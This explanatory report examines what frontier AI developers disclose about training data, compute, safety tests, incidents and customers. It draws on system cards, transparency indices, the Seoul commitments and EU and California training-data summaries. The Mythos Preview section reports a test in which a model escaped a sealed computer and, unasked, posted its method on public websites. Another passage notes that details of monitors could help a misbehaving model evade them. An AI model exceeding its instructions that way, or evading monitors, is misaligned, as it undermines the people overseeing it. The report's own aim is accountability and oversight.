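# Opacity in frontier AI development: closed training, open-weight release and military contracts

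## What frontier AI developers disclose, and to whom

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and they decide much of what outsiders learn about training data, safety tests, accidents and customers. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act have begun to limit that discretion. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by researchers, scores developers on what they make public. Most of what outsiders know about a given model still comes from documents its developer wrote.

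The two most important of these documents are the system card and the safety framework. A system card, which some companies call a model card, describes a particular model's abilities, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. A safety framework is a standing policy that applies to one model after another. In it, the developer names the dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with making biological weapons, and sets capability thresholds, the levels at which it promises further safeguards. To judge whether a company kept the promises in its framework, a reader needs the evidence in its system cards.

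These documents often have gaps, and outsiders can't easily tell why. A company may leave out a test result because it never ran the test or because publishing the result would help criminals.

### One model, from data to customers

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful case because Anthropic decided against a general release but still wrote more than 240 pages about the model in its *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April.

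Anthropic built its training data by combining pages that its crawler, ClaudeBot, gathered from public websites with public and private datasets and synthetic data, meaning text that other models had generated. In the card, Anthropic calls the result a "proprietary mix" and gives no list of sources, quantities or proportions. A website operator can tell whether ClaudeBot visited, but not whether Anthropic kept the site's pages after filtering. A firm that sold Anthropic a dataset knows what it sold, but only Anthropic knows everything the mix contains.

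Training produces further information: the architecture, the number of parameters (the numerical values that the model learns), how many chips the run used and how many weeks it took, and snapshots of the model saved during training. One version, which Anthropic calls "helpful only", has no safeguards, and testers use it to find out what the model could do if misused. The card gives none of the technical figures from training.

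Outsiders usually first examine a model during testing. Anthropic ran many of the tests itself and also gave the model to external groups, including government organisations, to examine risks such as hacking, weapons of mass destruction and manipulation. The public reads Anthropic's summary of what those groups found. For its study of the model's behaviour alone, Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts, and its experts read hundreds or thousands by hand. The card contains test scores and selected excerpts, so readers can follow Anthropic's reasoning but cannot redo the analysis.

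Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the date on the card, after a 24-hour safety review. It later recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. In one test, an early version was told to break out of a sealed computer and message the researcher in charge. It did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Anthropic concedes that the review missed the most worrying behaviours, which emerged only in later monitored use.

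Outsiders know of these incidents because Anthropic described them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that internal models are by default less transparent than released ones, which third parties can test before release and the public can scrutinise afterwards.

Anthropic restricted the eventual release to partners that maintain important software, under terms that limit the model to cybersecurity work. The company said it did this because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. According to a footnote, the company's safety framework did not require the restriction. The company gives the public an outline of such a decision but not the deliberations behind it.

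Once customers start using a model, their use creates a new record of prompts, answers and misuse. For this type of model, the customer and whoever runs the service normally hold that record. But when an armed force runs the model on a classified network, a government computer network for secret information that uncleared company staff cannot enter, even the developer may not know what the model is doing.

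### Why downloadable weights do not reveal the data

Mythos Preview is a closed model, meaning outsiders can use it only through a service that its developer or a partner controls. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the trained parameters, also called weights. They can then count the parameters, alter the model, or test it without asking permission. Meta included the parameter count in the name of its open-weight Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters.

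The training data is another matter because of how training works. The *Model Documentation Form*, part of the EU Code of Practice (a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the AI Act), includes a sample description of the process. The developer begins with random weights. A program then has the model predict the next word across a very large body of text, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch of predictions to reduce the error. A later stage adjusts the weights again to fit human preferences. The final weights are the result of all these small changes. The program does not store the text or record which documents changed a given weight.

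The form gives 73 billion parameters as a sample model size and, in a separate entry, 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) as a sample quantity of data. A model with both figures would have about 200 training tokens for every parameter, far too many for its weights to hold a copy of the text. Models do memorise some passages, and a skilled user can sometimes extract them. Extracting a passage is good evidence that it appeared somewhere in the data, but failing to extract one doesn't show that it was absent.

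A developer that publishes weights still has to decide separately what else to release. On the form, training data, data-processing code and training code are "additional assets", which a developer lists if it has made any available. The weights also do not contain the developer's test results or its record of internal incidents.

### Four audiences

What frontier AI developers disclose depends on who receives the information. The public sees what a developer publishes. Regulators, such as the EU's AI Office, can request more and must keep much of it confidential. Auditors work under confidentiality agreements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines their task as rigorous third-party evaluation of a developer's systems and practices, and verification of its safety and security claims, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Government customers, the agencies and armed forces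 that buy the model, learn what their contracts entitle them to. They also have information about their own use that the developer may lack. One department may regulate a developer while another buys from it, and what the regulator learns does not automatically reach the buyer.

A developer that follows the EU Code discloses the size of a closed model in different detail to different recipients. If the model has 73 billion parameters, the developer must give the AI Office that number, on request, to at least two significant figures. National authorities, also on request, get only a range, in this case 50 to 100 billion. Companies that build products on the model get the same range without having to ask. The Code's form has no column for the public, for auditors or for government buyers as such. The top range is "more than one trillion", so a national authority could not tell a model of 1.1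 trillion parameters from one of ten trillion. The gap is wider for the computation used in training, which the AI Office gets to two significant figures and national authorities get to an order of magnitude, while the companies downstream get nothing.

Anthropic published a risk report on Mythos Preview with some passages redacted. It made the full text available to its technical staff and promised it to some external reviewers, whom it would ask whether the redactions were appropriate. This gives the public a limited second opinion, but a reviewer who disagrees may not be free to explain why. Reuters, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, reported in October 2026 that one contract barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

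Those who receive a developer's statement also can't necessarily check it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outside party has access to the models and the systems around them. This applies to confidential filings to regulators as well as to public system cards.

### The GPT-4 report

Developers used to disclose more about how they built their models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of parameters, 175 billion, and the mix of datasets. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company withheld the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

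OpenAI disclosed few technical details about GPT-4. It said the model was a Transformer (the standard design for language models) that predicted the next token, trained on public and licensed data and then tuned with human feedback. OpenAI also showed that it had forecast the model's final error rate from much smaller training runs. But its chart gives the compute for each run only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can judge the accuracy of the forecast but can't tell how much compute OpenAI used.

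Outsiders had to guess, so *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used that chart and published scaling rules to estimate the size of the training set. The result depended on the model's architecture, which OpenAI had not disclosed. One assumption about the architecture implied some 28 trillion tokens, while another implied 2 trillion and a base model of about 1.1 trillion parameters.

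The report was also a turning point for what it included. It contained a long system card on risks such as disinformation and cyberattack, and OpenAI used the report to commit to independent auditing. The company also planned to give further technical details to third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness, but in that passage it didn't name them or give a date. Three years later, the Mythos Preview card similarly gives a great deal of detail about how the model behaves and very little about how Anthropic built it.

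### What the reasons for secrecy cover

Competition gives developers a reason to withhold a model's architecture, training method, choice of data and computing budget. Charnock and colleagues extend this reasoning to internal deployment, where details of compute or model families could alert a rival to a new training run well before release. Competition is a weak reason to withhold the result of a safety test, unless the result reveals how the model was made.

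Security covers a company's defences, including the protection of its weights against theft. Charnock and colleagues sensibly treat details of the monitors and filters that catch violations as more sensitive than a description of the training that shapes a model's conduct. A developer can describe that training without exposing a specific weakness, but an attacker or a misbehaving model could use details of the monitors and filters to evade them. Misuse is a related concern about the model's outputs. It justifies withholding, for example, the laboratory steps that a model supplied in a weapons test, but does not obviously justify withholding the fact that the test took place or who ran it.

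Legal liability gives developers a reason to withhold information, most directly about training data and accidents. Authors could use a list of the books in a dataset to see whether they might have a copyright claim, and a frank account of an accident could become evidence in court. OpenAI did not cite liability as a reason in 2023, so how much it influences any particular decision can only be inferred.

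A government, rather than the developer, decides what is classified. Classified information can include which units use a model, what they use it for and what results they get. Company staff with security clearances are not allowed to repeat the classified information they learn. Officials can also withhold information without classifying it. In August 2026 the Trump administration told a handful of technology firms that it would not publish its framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why.

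Embarrassment is another reason for withholding information, though companies do not offer it as a justification. Charnock and colleagues write that a developer may be reluctant to describe its safeguards if the description would show them to be poor.

### The case for disclosure

The arguments for disclosure also concern particular kinds of information. Outside overseers need to know about test results, incidents and internal use. Current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made this case in a June 2024 open letter, which Computer Weekly covered in *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*. They wrote that the companies had "only weak obligations" to share some of what they knew with governments, and none to share it with civil society. SB 53 and the EU Code have since added duties towards regulators.

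Finding mistakes requires detailed information about safeguards, but only experts need to see it. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Accountability depends on publication, because it is hard to hold a company to a promise that nobody outside it has read. Scientific researchers need to know how a model was trained. Authors and people whose personal details may be in a dataset have an interest in knowing where the data came from, and citizens have an interest in knowing how their armed forces use the models.

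Charnock and colleagues propose settling most of these conflicts by giving the public summaries and giving regulators and trusted third parties the sensitive detail. This seems right for security and misuse, since an auditor can inspect a filter without teaching anyone to evade it. Competition is harder to handle this way because some business secrets are also important to regulators. For example, the share of a company's computing that goes to its internal models is one of the better signs of how fast the company is automating its own research. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the developers told Reuters that such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions. Charnock and colleagues admit that no choice of audience helps a company whose real worry is that the regulator will find its practices inadequate.

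### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the same voluntary commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the full text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. Each also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

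The companies also promised to be publicly transparent about how they did this, with two exceptions. They could withhold information if publishing it would add to the risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to an extent "disproportionate to the societal benefit". The companies agreed that trusted actors, such as their home governments, should still receive what the public could not, "as appropriate". Neither exception mentions liability or embarrassment, but each company does its own weighing, and outsiders cannot judge whether it was fair without seeing what was withheld. OpenAI's own framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, is looser. It lets the company redact or summarise results "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety", and the clause does not mention societal benefit.

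The timing is also vague. The companies agreed to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training", which leaves open what they should tell others at that stage. Belfield (2025) addresses this question in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*

The Seoul commitments mostly spread the use of safety frameworks, which some companies already had. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, dates the first such policies to September 2023. Four more companies later joined the original sixteen signatories, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, nine of which contained capability thresholds. Six of the original signatories do not appear on METR's list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. A company could also keep all of the commitments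 without publishing anything about where its training data came from or which armed forces use its models.

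## Scoring developers on what they disclose

System cards are hard to compare because each developer chooses what to put in its own. The Foundation Model Transparency Index instead checks every developer against the same 100 disclosures. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, whether or not it is among the most capable.) The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025 and covers 13 companies. In late July 2026 it was still the newest edition on the project's website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs. The latest scores therefore describe the models of spring 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and xAI's Grok 3, which the companies have since replaced.

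### How a developer earns a point

The Index has 100 indicators, each worth one point, with no partial credit. A developer therefore gains as much by naming its web crawler as by stating how much data it trained on. Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model, including data, computing power and money. Another 30 concern the model itself: its design, its test results, its safeguards and how the developer released it. The last 36 concern what happens after release, from the rules for users to the five largest government contracts for the model.

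For each indicator, the researchers wrote a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and a sample answer. Two researchers scored every answer independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the others by discussion. Each company then saw its provisional scores and could object or supply more information. On average, companies clarified or updated their answers on about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by almost ten points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much time its staff spend on the exercise.

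A developer can earn a point by clearly stating its practice, whether or not the practice is good. IBM earned three points on newly commissioned human data by explaining that it had acquired none. It earned another on payments for licensed data, even though it said a contract barred it from describing its terms with one supplier. A developer that doesn't know how much energy its training run used can still earn the point by explaining what information it lacks and why.

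The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own models. Seven did: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer, an American firm that sells models to businesses. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. The researchers used public documents to write reports for six other companies they considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. An AI agent built on Claude 4 searched the same sources. On average, it found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information on eight. The researchers checked what it found and set all the scores themselves.

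A company that writes its own report can reveal information for the first time, while a researcher can only find what is already public. The seven companies that submitted reports average 54 points, and the other six average 25. Some of that gap probably reflects a real difference in openness. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as terms of use or downloadable weights. On these, the companies that submitted reports averaged 4.6 out of six and the others 3.5. This gap is much smaller than the one in the full scores, so a company that didn't submit a report scores low partly for that reason.

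### One indicator, two companies

Indicator 21 covers the computing power, or compute, that a developer used for the final training run. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic. To earn the point, a developer must give the total to at least one significant figure and explain how it measured the compute.

Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* includes IBM's answer on compute. The company measured 6.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per chip-hour and multiplied this by 832,102 chip-hours to get 5.66 × 10²³ operations. The researchers gave it the point, although the figure is for Granite 3.0 8B and the Index lists Granite 3.3 for IBM. OpenAI's answer in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* is "Not disclosed", and it received no point. OpenAI gave the same answer and received the same score on the other compute indicators, including the one for the name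 of its compute provider.

Other indicators take more judgement. Indicator 1 covers whether a developer says how it acquired its data. OpenAI wrote that it used publicly available information, information from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers "provide or generate". The scorers found this unclear and gave OpenAI no point, but they gave Anthropic one. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes a passage from the Claude 4 system card that lists public web pages, third parties, data-labelling services, paid contractors, users who had opted in, and Anthropic's own generated data. This is more specific than OpenAI's answer, but neither company gave quantities. When decisions are this close, a difference of two or three points between companies means little.

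### The scores by area

The mean score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, and xAI tied for last with 14. In one passage the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the higher figures produce the published mean.

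The table gives the percentage of available points that companies earned in the 15 main areas. It leaves out four small areas with 11 indicators between them.

| Area (number of indicators) | Mean | IBM | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition (12) | 31 | 100 | 25 | 8 | 0 |
| Data properties (5) | 15 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute (9) | 26 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Model information (4) | 38 | 100 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
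| Model access (4) | 40 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Capabilities (4) | 40 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Risks (5) | 32 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Model safeguards (5) | 37 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Release (8) | 69 | 100 | 75 | 63 | 50 |
| Usage data (5) | 25 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Impact (7) | 29 | 86 | 29 | 14 | 0 |
| Monitoring after release (7) | 43 | 100 | 57 | 71 | 0 |
| Rules for model behaviour (4) | 67 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
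| Rules for users (5) | 69 | 80 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Safeguards for customers (5) | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 |

Companies disclose most where disclosure helps them. All 13 publish a log of changes to the model and terms of use, which set out who is liable. Twelve publish results from capability tests, which help advertise their models, but only AI21 Labs and IBM release the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat those tests. No company adequately reports how much of its test material was also in its training data, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported risk tests when they released their models.

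Training data is the weakest area. Eight companies earned none of the five points for data properties, which cover the amount of data, its languages and subjects, outside access to it and whether others could reconstruct it. Only IBM names the firms that license data to it, although the press has reported many licensing deals. Wan and colleagues blame copyright lawsuits for some of the lack of disclosure. They expect scores to improve now that the EU's AI Act requires a public summary of training data.

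### Training compute

Compute is a rough measure of how large a training effort was and how much money and energy it used. Nine of the 13 companies name their compute provider, which is often the company itself, but few disclose more. Only IBM and Writer state the compute for the final run, the total including experiments, and the energy and water used. DeepSeek comes third with four of the nine points, for disclosing its provider, its hardware, the length of the run and how it divides compute among its teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Midjourney have no points.

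Experiments can take far more resources than the final run. IBM estimates that the whole Granite 3.0 family took 5.30 × 10²⁴ operations, more than nine times as many as the final run of the 8B model, although that total includes the other models in the family. It puts the cost of the 8B model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. Writer says its model cost $7 million to $8 million. No other company in the Index gives a cost.

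These are small sums for the industry, and IBM's eight-billion-parameter model is also small. Wan and colleagues point out that the developers whose models probably used the most compute, by outside estimates, disclose the least about it. Google told the researchers that compute figures, combined with parameter counts and a description of the data, could reveal its methods to rivals and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic gives a more general reason, using the same sentence for 27 indicators to say that the information is proprietary and withheld to protect its competitive position.

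Outsiders can estimate some totals without a developer's help. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. That estimate combines research, training and serving customers, so it doesn't show how much compute went into any one model.

Environmental figures are even scarcer. Ten companies disclose none of the main ones. Among the large American technology companies with billions of users, only Meta discloses any. It estimates that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, before accounting for its renewable energy purchases.

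### Business customers and consumers

Wan and colleagues grouped the companies by type of customer. They counted a company as a hybrid if it had both a consumer app in Google's store and a paid service for software developers. The four that sell mainly to businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) average 68 points. The seven hybrids, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, average 30. The two consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney, average 22.5. The gap is widest for data, compute and other inputs, where the business-facing companies earn about five times as many points as the rest.

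The researchers suggest that business customers demand more transparency because they take on a model's risks when they build it into their products. IBM treats transparency as a selling point, and IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* advertises the company's score of 95 and its 23-point lead over the runner-up.

All four business-facing companies also wrote their own reports, however, and most of the others did not. Among the seven companies that did, the business-facing four still average 68, while Google, OpenAI and Meta average 36. But Amazon, one of the four, scored 39, much closer to Google than to IBM. The gap therefore comes from the other three, none of which competes with OpenAI or Anthropic to build the most capable model. Having fewer secrets worth keeping may explain their higher scores as much as selling to businesses does.

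The five open-weight developers in the Index score higher on average than the eight closed developers, but AI21 Labs and IBM account for the lead. The other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, average 30.

The researchers disclose some ties to the companies they score. The Stanford centres that house the Index have partnerships with Google and IBM, and Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. The paper says that the team had finalised all the scores by then, that he had no further part in the project, and that a colleague reviewed his work. Readers can also check individual decisions, because the team publishes each company's answers with the score and a reason for it.

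### How much of the fall is real

The Index's mean score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Most of the 17-point fall comes from a change in which companies the Index covers, though Wan and colleagues describe the fall as a deterioration in transparency.

The average score of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by between five and six points, from about 55 to 49. Adding the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which average 21.5, lowers the 2025 mean by another eight or nine points. The remaining three points or so of the overall decline come from the loss of companies that left the Index after 2024, which had scored higher on average than those that stayed.

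Even the smaller drop mixes changes in developers' behaviour with changes in the scoring. Only nine of the 100 indicators are the same as in 2024. The researchers adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, deliberately making several stricter. In 2024 a developer could earn a point with any clear description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically worked to improve in the later stages of training. Other changes made points easier to get. For example, a developer now has to name only its five largest data sources. Rescoring the 2024 reports under the 2025 rules would show the net effect, but the paper compares selected answers instead.

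The average also combines large gains and large losses. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while Mistral fell by 37, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14. The average drop is about two points if Mistral is excluded and about ten if IBM is excluded. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its flagship changed from an open-weight model to a closed one. The 2024 scores may be a high baseline, because companies could submit reports for the first time that year, and on average each used them to publish new information on more than 16 indicators.

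Some companies did become more secretive, though, in ways that changes in scoring can't explain. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs had disclosed its training compute, its energy use and the size of its dataset (1.2 trillion tokens), but later withheld all three. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, released none for Llama 4. Companies have also become less willing to take part. Of those contacted, 74% submitted reports in 2024 and 30% in 2025. The evidence supports a real decline at several large developers, but not a fall of 17 points across the industry.

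### Why another scorecard ranks xAI near the top

The *AI Transparency Atlas*, a paper from December 2025, gives xAI about 80%, alongside Anthropic and Microsoft and ahead of most other developers. In the Index, xAI is joint last with 14 points out of 100.

The two scorecards count different things, which is part of the explanation. In the Atlas, safety evaluation makes up 25% of the score and critical risks another 20%, with less weight on technical specifications. In the Index, 34 of the 100 points concern data, compute and other inputs, and xAI earned only one of them, for naming its compute provider. But this can't be the whole explanation, because without those 34 points xAI would still have earned only 13 of the remaining 66, or 20%. It also scored zero for risks and for model safeguards, the areas closest to those that count most in the Atlas. Greater weight on safety would therefore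 have lowered xAI's score if both teams had been reading the same documents.

The Index covers Grok 3, while the Atlas draws on documents for later models, including Grok 4.1. For the Atlas, language models extracted text from public documents and judged how completely it covered each of 23 topics. For the Index, people decided whether an answer contained particular facts, and gave no credit to a passage that addressed the topic without them. xAI may well have documented its later models better, but the two results don't show by how much, because the models, criteria and weights all differ.

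### Expert grades for safety practice

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an AI Safety Index that covers conduct as well as disclosure. Outside experts give each company letter grades after reviewing evidence that includes its risk assessments, safety framework and internal governance. The institute also campaigns on AI safety, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its choice of what to grade reflects its view that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and readers who doubt that view may put less weight on some of the grades.

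No company scored above a C+ in the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), which uses evidence collected up to 8 November 2025. The report concludes that even the best performers lack concrete safeguards, independent oversight and credible long-term plans for managing risk. It places the other companies far behind them on basic transparency.

Such grades depend heavily on the standard used. An earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025*, gave the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu.AI failing grades overall. The report cautions that it grades companies on self-governance and information-sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI, which leaves less need for self-governance. Wan and colleagues similarly acknowledge that some indicators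 in their own Index may reflect American or Western assumptions, for example about how a company works with its government.

The institute also relies partly on what companies tell it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire that includes questions about how companies handle whistleblowers. A company's description of its policy is weaker evidence than the policy itself, because outsiders can check the full text for restrictive terms. As of July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the index to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. It did so after journalists reported on the policy's highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses.

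### Statements and facts

A grade or a point can be correct under the scoring rules even if it is based on a false statement. The Transparency Index researchers use only what companies say officially. They exclude press reports because these may be biased and the companies may not have confirmed them. This keeps rumours out of the scores, but it also prevents a journalist's evidence against a company's claim from lowering the company's score.

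IBM's compute figures show how an error could go unnoticed in the scoring. IBM says it trained Granite 3.0 8B on 768 chips over 120 days. Running continuously, those chips would have logged about 2.2 million chip-hours, but IBM reports 832,102, which they could have completed in about 45 days. The run may have had long interruptions, or the 120 days may include other work. But the researchers gave IBM a point each for the number of chips, the duration and the total compute, and their published reasons don't mention the mismatch. Readers can at least notice the problem from what IBM disclosed, whereas they can't check OpenAI's figures because it disclosed none of them.

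Some indicators bring a claim closer to verification. If a developer publishes the code and prompts behind a test, others can rerun it. Only IBM has done this for its risk tests, and no company has done it for tests of how well its safeguards work. Outside access to the training data would also help. IBM earned the point for that indicator by naming Schellman LLC, which had access to the data as part of an audit for ISO 42001 certification. The point did not depend on what Schellman found.

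## Public summaries of training data

Training data is one of the weakest areas in the Transparency Index. The EU's AI Act (since August 2025) and California's AB 2013 (since January 2026) require developers to publish a summary of their training data, but not a list of every source. The largest developers have answered the most important questions so vaguely that an author or website owner usually can't tell whether a model was trained on their work.

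### The European form

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU, including open-weight models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must fill in, which covers every stage of training.

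A provider first identifies the model and gives the amount, types and languages of the training data, along with the latest date of collection. It then describes the data's sources: public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and any others. Finally, it explains how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The Commission protects trade secrets by requiring less detail about some sources than others. A provider must name a public dataset if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images. It only has to say whether it licenses data from copyright holders and what types of data the deals cover, because the copyright holders already know about the deals. It must name other private datasets only if they are publicly known. It must also list the top 10% of the domain names it crawled, ranked by amount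 of content. Smaller firms list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. No provider has to list individual works or give the proportions of its data mix.

The size ranges are broad. For text, the options are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so the largest dataset in the middle range could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the think tank Open Future, which had proposed a more demanding form, criticises the lack of precise figures.

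Providers must publish a summary by the release date for any model released in the EU since 2 August 2025, and they have until 2 August 2027 for older models. A provider that trains a model on further data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can check whether a provider filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether a model was trained on a particular book or article.

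### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 covers generative AI systems released since 1 January 2022 that Californians can use, whether free or paid. Under section 3111 of the California Civil Code, developers had to post documentation on their websites by 1 January 2026, and must do so before each later release or substantial modification. The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers 12 items:

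- the sources or owners of the datasets, how the data serves the system's purpose, the number of data points and their types;
- whether the data includes copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of it;
- how the developer cleaned the data, when it collected the data and first used it, and whether it used synthetic data.

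California provides no form for the summaries that AB 2013 requires, and developers can give the number of data points in general ranges. The law has no exception for trade secrets, so a developer's main protection is that the summary need only be "high-level". The law exempts systems built for military or national security purposes and available only to federal agencies. It sets no penalty, but the state's attorney general could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

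OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a short statement about its systems in general. It gives the datasets' size as "trillions of tokens" and describes their sources in almost the same words that the Transparency Index's scorers had judged too unclear to earn a point. Anthropic's filing goes through the items one by one and explains more. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that neither company names a specific dataset, and expects other developers to follow their example.

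### Two European summaries compared

The European form produces more information. The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | More than 1 billion | More than 1 billion |
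| Audio and video | More than 1 million hours of each | "Not applicable" |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, plus unnamed datasets from platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Licensing deals with copyright holders | "Other", with a note on partnerships | Yes |
| Other private datasets | Yes, no names | Yes, no names |
| Crawler and dates | GPTBot, about March 2013 to May 2026 | ClaudeBot, March 2024 to July 2026 |
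| Top 10% of crawled domains | Types of site | Types of site, and endings such as .com |
| User interactions with the model | No | Yes |
| User data from other products | Yes, including ChatGPT and Codex | Yes |
| Models that generated synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | Types of model |
| Other sources | Data created by OpenAI and its vendors, some with professionals | "Acquired physical texts" |

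Neither company lists the domains it crawled. Google's summary for Gemma 4, an open-weight model, also gives only types of site, such as educational and government sites. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, found no provider that named the websites it crawled.

Some of OpenAI's answers are puzzling. Its crawling dates begin more than two years before the company existed. It may have obtained older crawls or given the dates of the pages, but it doesn't explain. OpenAI also reports using public datasets of images, audio and video, but the only large public dataset it names is Common Crawl, which it lists only for text. Under the 3% rule, a developer with no large public dataset for one of these media types must have used at least 34 smaller ones of that type. OpenAI may have done so, or it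 may have left out a large dataset.

OpenAI's "No" on user interactions could also mislead. It seems to mean that nobody had yet used Astra itself, because OpenAI then says it may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, subject to their settings. Anthropic marks audio as "not applicable" but says speech-to-text models produced some of its synthetic data. This suggests that Anthropic trained the model on transcripts of recordings it does not identify.

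### What a reader can find out

The summaries list the names of the crawlers, so copyright holders can block them in future. They also list Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but neither company says which of its regularly released versions it used. The owner of a website that appears in only some versions therefore can't tell whether the model was trained on it. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the Opus 5 summary doesn't show whether Reddit was a source. Authors learn even less, because neither summary names a book or publisher.

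The disclosures most useful to a privacy regulator concern user data. Anthropic says it may train on chats and coding sessions if users allow it or send feedback, and on data from its employees' use of internal models. OpenAI says it filters its data to reduce personal information. Neither company says how many people's data it used, how much personal information remained after filtering, or which social networks, if any, it crawled, so a regulator would have to use its own powers to find out.

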